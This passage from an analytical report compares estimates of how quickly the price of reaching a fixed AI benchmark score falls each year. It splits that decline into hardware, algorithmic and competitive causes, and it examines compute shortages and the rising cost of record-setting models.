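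This gave falls of 5× to 10× a year for GPQA Diamond and AIME. The average for SWE-bench Verified was similar but much less certain, since the team had only 21 data points from 19 models. When they included the dominated models, the falls were smaller by almost a factor of two. One explanation they offer is that developers also optimise models for other things, such as speed.

A single regression assumes that every score gets cheaper at the same rate, but the team's results show otherwise. When they sorted models into bands by GPQA Diamond score and fitted each band separately, the price fell 1.7× a year in the lowest band and 31× a year in the highest. In the band from 40% to 60%, the price dropped too suddenly for a straight line to fit well.

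The cost-of-pass results differ almost as much between two mathematics benchmarks. Erol and colleagues tracked the frontier from May 2024 to February 2025. In their results, as quoted by Gundlach and colleagues, the price fell by a factor of 24.5 per year on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, and by a factor of 3.23 per year on the harder AIME 2024.

The frontier cost-of-pass includes the cost of a human expert, which probably explains part of the difference. Suppose a benchmark has 30 problems, models can solve 24 of them for a cent each, and an expert charges $10 for each of the other six. The average cost is $2.01 a problem. If the models become ten times cheaper, the average falls only to $2.00. So on a hard benchmark, the frontier cost-of-pass falls mainly when a model solves problems that previously needed a person, and cheaper tokens hardly affect it.

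Two other estimates rely on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, estimates that the cost of running the index falls about 73× a year. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, from the consultancy CatalystNeuro, uses Artificial Analysis's cost per task and estimates that a given level of performance cost about a thirtieth as much in August 2026 as a year earlier. Both estimates are harder to interpret than results on a single benchmark because the tests in the index change.

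### The price of thought

The most complete estimate so far is *The plunging price of thought*, which Roodman wrote with Emberson for Epoch AI in September 2026. It covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. Like Gundlach and colleagues, Roodman and Emberson priced finished work instead of tokens. They also searched more widely for the cheapest way to reach each score, comparing reasoning settings and token budgets as well as models. The frontier in their published data contains 87 models.

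Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given score fell by about 47% a quarter. At that rate, the price after four quarters is about 8% (0.53⁴) of the original, a fall of about 13×. Their summary gives a range by type of benchmark.

| Benchmarks | Fall per quarter | Price-fall factor |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 39–43% | 7× to 10× |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16× to 19× |
| Average of all five | about 47% | 13× |

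This spread is narrow compared with the earlier estimates, which ran from 9× to 900×. The top of Gundlach and colleagues' range roughly matches the top of the range for games, although the two teams used different benchmarks, periods and statistical methods.

The price of a given score falls more slowly as the score ages. When a score is new, its price falls by about 66% a quarter, which would be 75× over a full year. Two years later it is falling by 32% a quarter, or 4.7× a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium while it is the only one offering a given level of performance, and that competition and better technology then push the price down quickly until most of the easy savings are gone.

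If the rate slows steadily between those two points, a new score would get about 37 times cheaper in its first year and about 9 times cheaper in its second. A buyer who applied 13× to both years would overestimate the price after one year and, because the early fall is so large, still overestimate it after two. In the third year, 13× would be much too fast. The 75% score on GPQA Diamond belongs to the early part of this pattern. It got 725 times cheaper in just under 18 months, a rate of more than 80× a year.

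The slowdown also helps explain the earlier results. Epoch AI's 880× is for a score that GPT-4o had reached only seven months before, and its 9× is for one that was already cheap when the series began. The slowdown also fits the gap between 1.7× in Gundlach and colleagues' lowest band and 31× in their highest, since by 2024 models had been reaching the low scores for years.

#### Three years or five

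Roodman and Bye's summary begins by applying the 13× figure to "the past five years", but the five benchmarks cover only the last three. The full report's wording is "Over the past three years", as quoted by the economist Tabarrok (2026) in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. The five-year claim relies on what Roodman and Bye call coarser evidence, which goes back to November 2021, when OpenAI made GPT-3 generally available.

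Epoch AI's older token prices offer a rough check on the extra two years. A million tokens from GPT-3 cost $60 in November 2021. By October 2024, a million tokens from Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a small Google model that scores higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, cost 7 cents. The fitted line through that series falls about 12× a year. Token prices are a fair measure for this period because none of the models in the series generated reasoning tokens. But the check covers only one benchmark and one score threshold, so the 13× figure is much better supported from 2023 onwards than before.

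#### How far to trust it

Roodman and Bye say their numbers are probably representative but that readers shouldn't treat them as exact. Benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what customers pay for useful work. A reader who commented on the summary argued that real work also involves retries, checks and a person's approval, and predicted that the total price would fall much more slowly. That seems likely, because a person's time doesn't get 13 times cheaper each year. If a task costs $1 in model use and 50 cents in checking, a 13× fall in the model's price cuts the total from $1.50 to about 58 cents, a factor of only 2.6.

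### What happens when the score isn't fixed

Token prices also fall without adjusting for quality, but much more slowly. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, collected 62 list prices from 2020 to 2026 and sorted the models into three tiers, largely by price. Economy models cost less than $0.50 per million input tokens, mid-tier models between $0.50 and $5, and flagship models more than $5. Prices halved every 1.10 years in the economy tier and every 1.55 years in the middle tier, which means they fell by factors of about 1.9 and 1.6 a year. The flagship tier's halving time was 3.59 years, but there was hardly any trend, since the fitted line explained only 3% of the variation.

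An economy model from 2026 is much better than one from 2023, and Du's halving times don't account for the improvement. Du acknowledges that Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 10 cents per million input tokens, beats the original GPT-4, at $30, on most benchmarks. Sorting models into tiers by price also limits how far prices can fall within a tier. If a developer replaces a $6 flagship with an equally good model at $3, the new model joins the middle tier, and the flagship average doesn't reflect the saving.

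Zhu applied economists' two standard ways of handling quality to AI prices from January 2025 to July 2026. A matched-model index, which follows the price of each model that stays on sale, fell only 7% a year. A hedonic index, which uses regression to estimate the price of a model of constant quality in each month, fell about 40% a year, or 1.7×, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Zhu measured quality on a capability scale built from 64 benchmarks.

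The matched-model index misses most of the fall in price because AI companies rarely cut the price of an existing model. They release a better one at a similar price instead. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, found the same pattern on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch easily between models. The posted price of closed models changed in only 4.8% of months, but the quality-adjusted price of using a model fell about 70% a year, or 3.3×, because of new releases. A customer who never switches models therefore gets almost none of the price falls in the threshold studies.

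Even the hedonic figure of 1.7× is far below Roodman's 13×. Zhu's main index gives equal weight to every listing, including expensive models that a threshold study would ignore as soon as a cheaper model matched them. Zhu could test weighting by use in only one subset, 56 models on OpenRouter in 2025. Prices there fell about 7× a year with equal weights and about 22× a year with each model weighted by the number of tokens it processed. The subset is small and the intervals are wide, but buyers seem to move towards the models that are getting cheaper.

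Zhu also looked at only the cheapest models, as a threshold study would. Among models above the median capability of January 2025, the lowest price per token fell 1.6× a year, and above the 75th percentile it fell 2.3×. These rates are still much lower than other threshold estimates, and measuring price per token instead of per task can't explain the gap on its own. Zhu's period also leaves out the steep falls of 2023 and 2024, and its broad measure of capability is harder for a small, specialised model to match than a single score on one benchmark.

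### Why the estimates disagree

| Source | What it prices | Period | Price-fall factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Tokens, cheapest model at each threshold | 2021 to early 2025 | 9× to 900× |
| WeirdML results | Tasks, cheapest model at each threshold | mid-2023 to mid-2025 | 33× to 146× |
| CatalystNeuro | Tasks on a mixed index | year to August 2026 | about 30× |
| Roodman | Questions, cheapest model and setting | 2023 to 2026 | 13× |
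| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark runs, frontier models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5× to 10× |
| Erol and colleagues | Correct answers, with a human as fallback | May 2024 to February 2025 | 3.23× and 24.5× |
| Zhang and colleagues | Tokens, adjusted for quality | 2024 to 2026 | about 3.3× |
| Zhu | Tokens, average of all listings, adjusted for quality | January 2025 to July 2026 | about 1.7× |
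| Du | Tokens, not adjusted for quality | 2020 to 2026 | 1.2× to 1.9× |

#### Tokens or tasks

Suppose the price per token for a given score falls 100-fold in two years, but the new models use five times as many tokens to reach it. The cost of a task then falls only 20-fold. The yearly decline is 10-fold per token but about 4.5-fold per task. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason their figures are lower than Epoch AI's.

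A threshold study that ranks models by token price can pick the wrong model as the cheapest, because models differ in how many tokens they use. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight reasoning models on nine kinds of task. In 21.8% of pairwise comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more to use, in the worst case 28 times more.

Zhu tried to determine whether the price per completed task has fallen at all in the past two years, but couldn't. The data came from a single measurement of token use in mid-2026, which Zhu had to apply to earlier months as well, and covered only 14 of the 87 models on Roodman's frontier. Every interval for the trend included zero. This is not evidence that the price per task has stopped falling, and Zhu notes that the data can't test Roodman's result.

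#### Period and threshold

Gundlach and colleagues' data start in April 2024, so they miss the first year after GPT-4, when prices may have fallen unusually fast because the technology was so new. Half of the total fall in Zhu's 18-month index came in February and September 2025, mostly because DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano appeared. The index didn't fall at all from January to July 2026, but CatalystNeuro reported in August 2026 that the decline was speeding up. Both could be right, because Zhu's index averages the prices of everything on sale, while CatalystNeuro's figure describes the cheapest way to reach a given capability level.

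The starting point of a series can distort the result as much as its length. OpenAI released two reasoning models, o1-preview and the much cheaper o1-mini, on the same day, and they set the first price for a score of 35% on WeirdML. If o1-preview had come out one day earlier, the series would have started at its higher price and shown an enormous drop the next day, even though the only difference for buyers would have been getting o1-preview a day sooner. Starting each series a month or two after the first model reaches the threshold would reduce this problem, but it would also ignore some real price competition.

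#### How many models

A study that leaves out a cheap model overstates the price of reaching a score until another cheap model is released. A gap at the start of the series makes the price appear to fall faster than it did, and a gap at the end makes the fall appear slower. The Aider Polyglot results, for instance, lack many of the small models that could probably reach the lower scores for less today. Gundlach and colleagues had almost ten times as many models per benchmark as Epoch AI's 2025 study, so their trend depends less on any single release.

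Adding more models to the list doesn't help if their scores are misleading. When Zhu tested the ten benchmarks that anchor the capability scale, six showed signs that models may have seen the questions during training. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of the models, but it reduced the yearly fall in price from 2.4× to 1.5× on one version of the index. Threshold studies face the same risk, because a small, cheap model that has memorised some of the answers can reach the threshold without being as capable as the expensive model that set it. The price of the same performance then seems to fall further than it has.

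#### Which figure to use

For a buyer who can switch models and wants a known score at the lowest price, 13× is the best single figure, with 5× to 19× as a reasonable range. It is based on the price of finished tasks, covers several benchmarks and uses the longest detailed record. A score that models first reached a few months ago will probably get cheaper faster than that for a while, and one that is two years old will get cheaper more slowly. For a buyer who keeps the same model, the price will probably stay about the same.

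### Comparison with other technologies

Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of AI has fallen four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing, six times as fast as computing, 18 times as fast as lithium batteries, and 54 times as fast as electricity in the century up to 1973. If these multiples compare halving times, they imply the following.

| Technology | Time for the price to halve | Price-fall factor |
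|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed score | 3.2 months | 13× |
| DNA sequencing | 1.1 years | 1.9× |
| Computing | 1.6 years | 1.5× |
| Lithium batteries | 4.9 years | 1.15× |
| Electricity, to 1973 | about 15 years | 1.05× |

The figure for computing agrees with a separate calculation by Epoch AI on AI chips. After inflation, NVIDIA's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but delivers about 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. Over roughly nine years, that means the price of a given amount of performance halved every 1.7 years. Most of the fall in AI prices must therefore come from something other than cheaper hardware.

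Electricity is easier to price than AI because a kilowatt-hour did the same work in 1973 as in 1900, whereas a model that matches GPT-4 on an exam may be worse than GPT-4 at other jobs. The electricity series also covers a century, long enough to include slow decades, while the detailed AI record covers three years of a new industry. But even at 5× a year, the lower figure Gundlach and colleagues give, the price of AI would halve about every five months, still much faster than the price of electricity fell.

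The comparison also assumes that prices reflect what the product costs to make. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary, Nils Lehr pointed out that investors have allowed AI companies to sell at a loss, and suggested adding those losses to the price before comparing it with other technologies. This would raise the whole AI series, but would flatten the trend only if losses had grown relative to sales. If AI companies had lost half of what they spent in every year since 2023, the true cost would always have been double the price and would still have fallen 13× a year.

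## Why the price falls, and which causes may last

The price of a solved task can fall because chips deliver more computation per dollar, because models need less computation to reach the same score, or because sellers accept a smaller margin. Chips and algorithms could keep improving for years, but sellers can cut their margins only until they reach zero. A forecaster therefore needs to know how much of the past fall came from each cause.

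### Splitting the fall into three parts

Gundlach and colleagues, a team at MIT, treat the yearly price-fall factor as a product:

total fall = hardware × algorithms × competition.

Open-weight models make it possible to separate the parts of the price decline, because the team expects prices for these models to stay close to the cost of computing. The calculation for GPQA Diamond has four steps.

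1. Among all models on the frontier, the price of a given score fell 5.3× a year.
2. Among open-weight models alone it fell 4.6×. If these prices contain no markup, hardware and algorithms explain the whole 4.6×.
3. The cost of a fixed amount of computation fell about 30% a year, so a dollar's worth cost 70 cents a year later. That is a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43. Dividing 4.6 by 1.43 leaves 3.2× for algorithms.
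4. Dividing 5.3 by 4.6 leaves 1.15× for competition.

| | GPQA Diamond (90% interval) | AIME (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All frontier models | 5.3× (2.4 to 11.5) | 11.7× (5.3 to 25.9) |
| Open-weight frontier models | 4.6× (2.2 to 9.6) | 4.7× (1.9 to 11.3) |
| Hardware | 1.43× | 1.43× |
| Algorithms | 3.2× (1.5 to 6.8) | 3.3× (1.4 to 7.9) |
| Competition | 1.15× | 2.5× |

The estimate for algorithms is almost the same on both benchmarks, but competition is a minor cause on one and a major cause on the other. The intervals are too wide to show how much competition contributed. If the two AIME estimates were independent, the 90% interval for competition would run from about 0.8× to 8×, so thinner margins may have contributed nothing or been the main cause.

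The 3× figure also applies only to the best open-weight models. When the team included dominated models, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell 1.2× a year among open-weight models, with an interval from 0.6× to 2.4×. That is less than the hardware factor, so by the same method, algorithms would appear to have gotten slightly worse. The frontier figure is preferable because buyers can ignore dominated models, but it doesn't mean that a typical new open-weight model was three times as efficient as the last.

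An earlier post by the same team, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, reached a similar number using a different method. They compared the prices that hosts charged in mid-2025 for old and new models. Since hosts run every model on current hardware, differences in price should reflect the models and the software. In one regression, the price of a given score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, fell 3× to 4× a year. When they tracked the cheapest open model in each band of scores, the price fell about 12× a year.

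The team also cites an experimental study of energy use, led by Jon Saad-Falcon, which found a 3.1× gain with hardware held constant. That gain took two years, from 2023 to 2025, so it works out to about 1.8× a year and is weaker support for 3× a year than it first appears.

### Cheaper chips

The hardware factor of 1.43× is an average over many years, but chips improve in jumps. Epoch AI divided the computing performance of all AI chips sold each quarter by the money spent on them. Performance per dollar rose 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation.

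The MIT data run from April 2024 to November 2025, so they cover most of the jump. Chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. If every host had switched to new chips at once, hardware would account for 1.9× and algorithms for only 2.4×. But hosts keep their old chips running, so the true split probably lies between the two versions.

These figures use the peak speed on each chip's specification sheet, which is a poor guide to how fast the chip runs a language model, because generating text depends heavily on how quickly it can move data in and out of memory. In SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*, the newer of two Blackwell systems should have been at most 1.25 times better per dollar on paper. The best measured result was 2.31 times, because its extra memory allowed the model to be spread more efficiently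 across the rack.

Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) introduced an index that accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as raw speed. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combined the index with chip sales and found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6× while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6×. Each unit of raw computing therefore did about 1.8× as much agent work as a year earlier. If that gain came on top of the 49% rise in performance per dollar, hardware for agents would be getting about 2.6× cheaper a year. Applying this to the MIT figures would cut the algorithms' share from 3.2× to about 1.7×. This is only a rough test, because the periods don't match and GPQA Diamond is a set of short exam questions, not agent tasks. But it suggests that part of the gain the MIT team credits to algorithms came from hardware.

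NVIDIA claims much larger gains for its next generation. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that the Vera Rubin system produces tokens for agentic coding at one thirty-fifth of what they cost on the GB300. NVIDIA made the measurements itself, and maximum gains like this often come from conditions in which the older system performs badly. A tenth of that improvement would still equal more than two years of progress at 49% a year.

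Buyers don't automatically receive these savings, since NVIDIA sets the price of its chips. Google pays production cost plus a manufacturing partner's margin for its own TPU v6e and gets about 2.6 times the average performance per dollar. OpenAI is taking the same approach with Jalapeño, a chip developed with Broadcom. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU* reports a claim of up to 1.9 times the throughput per kilowatt.

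A shortage could temporarily cancel the gains. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited the production of AI chips in 2025. Memory was still the bottleneck in October 2026, according to *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), and slow data-centre construction could further delay the chips' use. Alderson, a technology blogger, recorded a rise in the price of one type of ordinary computer memory from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025, and expected shortages of power and construction workers to delay data centres too. The newsletter FutureParty reported in spring 2026 that rents for Blackwell chips had nearly doubled. The newsletter is a weak source, but a doubling of rent would cancel about 21 months of chip progress at 49% a year.

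### Less computation for the same score

The cost of running a model depends mainly on how many parameters (the numbers it learns in training) it uses for each token, because both the arithmetic and the memory traffic grow in proportion to that number. The team's earlier post therefore divides algorithmic progress into ways of using fewer parameters and ways of making each parameter cheaper to use.

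Mixture-of-experts models are split into many sub-networks and send each token through only a few, so they use fewer parameters per token. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token. Distillation trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. A developer can also train a small model for much longer than usual, which raises the cost of training but lowers the cost of every later answer.

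Reasoning models can also become cheaper to use by learning to think in fewer tokens. GPT-6 Astra, for example, uses a third as many tokens as its predecessor on coding tasks. The MIT paper prices whole benchmark runs, so it would capture this kind of saving. The earlier post would miss it because it priced tokens.

#### Serving software

Better software can produce far more tokens with the same chips. A server has to read the model's parameters from memory for every token it generates, but it can share each reading among all the users it is serving. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates the effect for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 NVIDIA chips, with requests of 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. For each batch of requests, moving data takes 869 milliseconds plus half a millisecond per user, and computing takes 1.5 milliseconds per user. The two can overlap, so the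 slower one determines how long the batch takes. The rack would produce about 109,000 tokens a second with 100 users and about 667,000 with 870 users, which cuts the cost of each token to about a sixth. Beyond 870 users, computing is the slower step, so adding users doesn't increase the number of tokens per second.

Another technique, speculative decoding, uses a small draft model to predict several tokens ahead and has the main model check them all at once. Epoch AI estimates that it triples the speed of generating text. It doesn't speed up reading the input, so the overall speedup is 1.6× to 2×.

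Such improvements come quickly. Kim reports in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* that new software raised the output of one NVIDIA system by up to 2.7 times in six months, which cut the cost per token by more than 60%. NVIDIA claims up to five times better performance in four months on workloads that need fast replies. Both figures are best cases for hardware that was new at the time, when software has the most room to improve.

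#### How far these savings can go

Better serving software can cut costs only until it uses a chip's full capacity. When Epoch AI fitted its calculation to real measurements, servers were reaching about 65% of peak computing speed and 30% of peak memory speed. Perfect software would therefore make them at most about 1.5 times as fast where computing is the limit and 3.3 times as fast where memory is. Further savings have to come from better chips or from models that need less work per answer.

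Models may also have a minimum useful size. Among open-weight models on the MIT team's GPQA Diamond frontier of November 2025, mixture-of-experts models made up much of the middle and upper part. Dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, were cheapest at the lowest scores but scored no higher than about 60%. The team suspects that an expert stops being useful below a certain size, and that routing tokens between experts adds too much overhead in a small model. They don't treat the comparison as proof, because the mixture-of-experts models were often newer and may have had other advantages, such as better training data.

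Prices at the bottom of the frontier are consistent with a price floor. In the lowest band of GPQA Diamond scores, the price fell only 1.7× a year. Hardware accounts for a factor of 1.43× of that, which leaves about 1.2× for algorithms and competition together. The floor for a harder exam is presumably higher, but nobody has measured it.

### Open and closed models

The MIT method depends on open-weight prices being a fair measure of technical progress in general. But open-weight developers may copy closed models, for instance by training on their answers (distillation), in which case the price of a given score falls partly because of research they didn't do. Gundlach and colleagues count distillation as algorithmic progress. That makes sense for a buyer, but a forecaster has to consider that open-weight prices may keep falling at this rate only while closed models keep improving and developers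 keep releasing their own models for free.

The price of an open-weight model also leaves out the cost of training it, because the hosts didn't pay for that. If developers spend more on training so that smaller models reach the same score, the method records the result as better algorithms.

Open-weight models seem less competitive than in November 2025, when they made up much of the cheaper part of the GPQA Diamond frontier. A year later, Artificial Analysis's frontier included no Chinese models, and Chinese companies make the leading open-weight ones. The comparison isn't exact, because Artificial Analysis's tests include long office and coding jobs, which GPQA Diamond doesn't cover.

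Measured by capability alone, open-weight models lag closed ones by a fairly steady amount of time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the gap at four months from January to June 2026, slightly wider than in October 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model. A longer lag gives companies with closed models more time to charge extra for a score that nobody else can match.

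### Thinner margins

Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI sells its GPT models at a gross margin of about 50% and that Moonshot sells Kimi K2.6 close to cost. A company with a 50% margin can halve its price before it loses money on each answer. If prices are falling 13× a year, as Roodman estimates, one halving equals about three months of the trend. For competition to contribute the 2.5× a year estimated for AIME, margins would have to fall from 60% to zero in one year, and that drop couldn't be repeated the next year.

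Developers can earn new profit margins when their models reach new scores, though. Roodman and Bye suggest that a new score's price falls fast at first because it includes an early premium. After two years the fall slows to 4.7× a year, close to the MIT estimates of 4.6× and 4.7× for open-weight models. The studies use different benchmarks, so the match may be a coincidence, but it would make sense if competition removes the premium first and later declines come from improvements in hardware and algorithms.

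Competition seems to have been strong in 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that the gap between the top models is shrinking and that companies increasingly compete on cost, reliability and usefulness. OpenAI and Anthropic both cut the token prices of their best models by 20% in November. A company that pulled well ahead of the others would have less reason to cut prices.

Prices below cost cause a different problem for the MIT method. Suppose a host sells an open-weight model at cost one year and an equally good one at 30% below that same cost the next. The price falls 1.43×, as much as the team attributes to a year of better chips, and the method counts the fall as algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues excluded free offers but not subsidised prices above zero. They also excluded price increases, which they attribute mostly to cheap hosts dropping old models, so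 the data might not show the end of a subsidy.

### Demand that outruns capacity

Prices could rise even if all three causes continue, because customers may want more computing than exists. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4× a year, while demand for tokens was growing about 10×. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips could have produced 20 billion output tokens a second for the short requests described above, but only 500 million for requests with 128,000 input tokens, which are closer to the work of a long-running agent. Demand was between 200 million and 4 billion, so there was plenty of capacity for chat but possibly too little for agents.

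The 4.6× growth in Li's November figure is faster than Epoch AI assumed in May, but less than half the growth in demand. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing power added each quarter by new chips has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from about 6× in 2023.

Epoch AI expected the price of tokens from large models to rise as a result, and everyday users to move to smaller ones. Anthropic had already reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours. The price cuts in November went against that forecast, at least for list prices. The demand estimate is also uncertain. It counts tokens from models of every size, and some of the growth in demand happened only because tokens got cheaper, so higher prices would slow it.

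A chip shortage would raise the price of computation, but the price of a fixed score could still fall if small models kept catching up with large ones. The forecast depends on which causes of the fall last. In the earlier example, a task costs $30 from a model and 50 cents from a person. At the MIT rate for GPQA Diamond, the model would become cheaper than the person in about two and a half years. Without competition it would take about three months longer, and if scarce chips also cancelled the hardware gains, it would take three and a half years in all. At the AIME rate, losing competition alone would lengthen the wait from 20 months to 32. If the price fell only 1.7× a year, as it did for the lowest scores, the wait would be nearly eight years.

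## Tracking what the highest score costs

Claude Opus 5.5 set the record on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in late October 2026, at $10.04 a task. Three weeks later, a model scoring one point lower was available for less than a tenth of that price, and the new top model, Claude Fable 5.2, cost more than 2.5 times the Opus 5.5 price.

### Why records cost more while prices fall

In the example from Gundlach and colleagues, prices fell 10× but the next record needed 100× as much computation, so it cost 10× as much. The cost of the record rises whenever the computation it needs grows faster than computation gets cheaper.

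In these data, the cost of running record-setting models rose 3× to 18× a year, while the price of a given score fell 5× to 10× a year. Without the price declines, that cost would have grown between 15× and 180× a year.

Part of the extra computation comes from the tasks themselves. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares the fewest tokens any agent needed for each of 289 software engineering and cybersecurity tasks with the time a skilled person would take. On the fitted curves, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs five to ten times as many tokens. If new records come from solving longer tasks, they will need more computation even if the agent wastes none.

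Evaluators also raise the cost when they replace easy tests with long ones. GPT-6 Astra's cost per task nearly doubled between the September and October versions of the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* gives a figure lower than either, $1.67, for the version in use when the model came out. Across the three versions, the model's cost per task almost quadrupled in eight weeks, though the model itself did not change.

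### Record costs in 2026

Anthropic's Fable models show the rise most clearly. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026) reports Artificial Analysis's finding that Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut the price of cached tokens by 75%. Fable 5.2 then cost about twice as much per task as Fable 5.1. The cost per task therefore rose about 2.4-fold between the start of July, when Fable 5 came out, and 9 November. That is equivalent to 12× a year, which is within the MIT range, but with only three releases in four months, it could easily be a fluke.

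Other releases lowered the cost. Opus 5.5 took the lead on version 5 at a lower cost than Fable 5.1, which had led the previous version. GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than GPT-6 Astra and probably cost less per task. The cost of OpenAI's cheaper Sol models fell even faster. On the late-September index, Artificial Analysis put GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.99 a task, GPT-6 Sol at $1.05 and GPT-6.1 Sol at 72 cents, while the score rose five points from the first to the last.

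All these costs are for maximum effort, which can overstate the price of breaking a record, because a model may beat the old score at a much cheaper effort setting. It therefore helps to record both the lowest cost of beating the old record and the cost of setting the new one. In mid-November the first was probably about $5, the estimated cost of GPT-6.2 Astra, and the second was $26.54.

### Separating progress from spending

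When scores and spending rise together, some of the improvement comes from better models and some from paying more per answer. Gundlach and colleagues separate the two with a pair of regressions. The first uses time alone:

logit(score) = α + β × *t*.

The second adds the cost of running the benchmark:

logit(score) = α′ + β′ × *t* + γ × log₁₀(cost).

*t* is in years, β is the yearly improvement without controlling for cost, β′ is the yearly improvement at a fixed cost, and γ is the gain from spending ten times as much on the same date. If β′ is much smaller than β, much of the apparent progress coincided with higher spending.

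The team fitted both equations to the models on the cost-capability frontier (the "Pareto sample"). The last column below can be calculated from the other numbers, because in a least-squares fit the drop from β to β′ equals γ times the yearly growth in log cost.

| Benchmark | Data points | β, time alone | β′, cost held fixed | γ, tenfold spending | Yearly growth in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
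| GPQA Diamond | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 0.57 | about 12× |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 1.10 | 0.89 | 0.73 | about 2× |
| AIME | 42 | 2.60 | 2.20 | 1.50 | about 2× |

A coefficient of 1.30 means that the odds of a correct answer, *s*/(1 − *s*), multiply by e^1.30, or 3.7, each year. A top score of 50% on GPQA Diamond would rise to 79% in a year. With cost held fixed, the odds only double and the score reaches 66%. Roughly half of the measured progress on this benchmark was associated with higher spending. The share is 19% on SWE-bench Verified and 15% on AIME.

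The time coefficient fell so far on GPQA Diamond because the cost of the frontier models rose about 12× a year, compared with about 2× on SWE-bench Verified and AIME. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that those two benchmarks gained more from reinforcement learning, which doesn't directly make a model more expensive to run. Extra spending didn't raise scores more on GPQA Diamond than on the other two. Ten times the spending would lift a 50% score to 64% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 82% on AIME.

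The smaller drops are also poorly measured. On SWE-bench Verified, the standard error of β is 0.57, so a drop of 0.21 could be noise. β′ measures progress at a fixed dollar cost, and a dollar buys more computing each year, so β′ reflects cheaper chips and thinner profit margins as well as better models.

The method doesn't work on record-setting models alone. The sample has only seven of them for GPQA Diamond and five for each of the other benchmarks, and record holders tend to become better and more expensive at the same time, so a regression can't separate the two changes. On GPQA Diamond, β is 1.00 whether or not the regression includes cost. On AIME, γ is −1.5, which would mean that spending more lowers the score. The finding that half of GPQA Diamond progress was associated with spending therefore applies to the whole frontier, including cheap models, and may not hold for records.

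Many published trends use time alone. Kaliaperumal (2026), in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, fitted the first equation to SWE-bench Verified scores from October 2024 to July 2026 and found that the odds of solving a task grew 5.8× a year, a β of about 1.76. The MIT figure of 1.10 comes from data that stop in November 2025. Kaliaperumal's series climbs from 77% in that month to 97% the following July, so models may have improved faster in 2026. Developers may also have spent more per task, and a fit without cost can't show which. (The series also mixes scores that companies reported with scores from independent testers.)

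### A second estimate of the price fall

The regression of score on time and cost also gives a price-fall factor. To find it, hold the score constant. The yearly gain β′ then has to cancel out against lower spending:

0 = β′ + γ × (yearly change in log₁₀ cost).

The log10 cost of reaching a fixed score changes by −β′/γ each year, so the cost falls by a factor of 10^(β′/γ). On GPQA Diamond, β′/γ is 0.68/0.57, or about 1.19, so the cost falls by a factor of about 16 each year.

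The answer depends heavily on the base of the logarithm, and with natural logarithms it would be e^1.19, or only 3.3×. Gundlach and colleagues write "log" without giving a base, but their published results are consistent only with base 10. Time alone explains 41% of the variation in GPQA Diamond scores, and time and cost together explain 88%, so cost explains 80% of the variation that time does not. Combining the coefficients with the team's separate regression of price on score should give the same share. It gives 80% with base 10 but an impossible 121% with natural logarithms. The results for the other two benchmarks also point to base 10.

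| Benchmark | β′/γ | Implied price-fall factor | Direct estimate (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1.19 | 16× | 5.3× (2.4 to 11.5) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.22 | 17× | 4.7× (0.7 to 32.2) |
| AIME | 1.47 | 29× | 11.7× (5.3 to 25.9) |

The implied factors are 2.5 to 3.5 times the direct ones, although both come from the same data. As with the steeper reverse regression in the GPT-4 example, the difference arises because the direct estimate attributes all the scatter to prices, while the implied one attributes it all to scores. On GPQA Diamond, one extra logit is associated with about 25 times the cost in the direct regression and about 57 times in the score regression. The score regression therefore implies a bigger saving from newer models for the same improvement.

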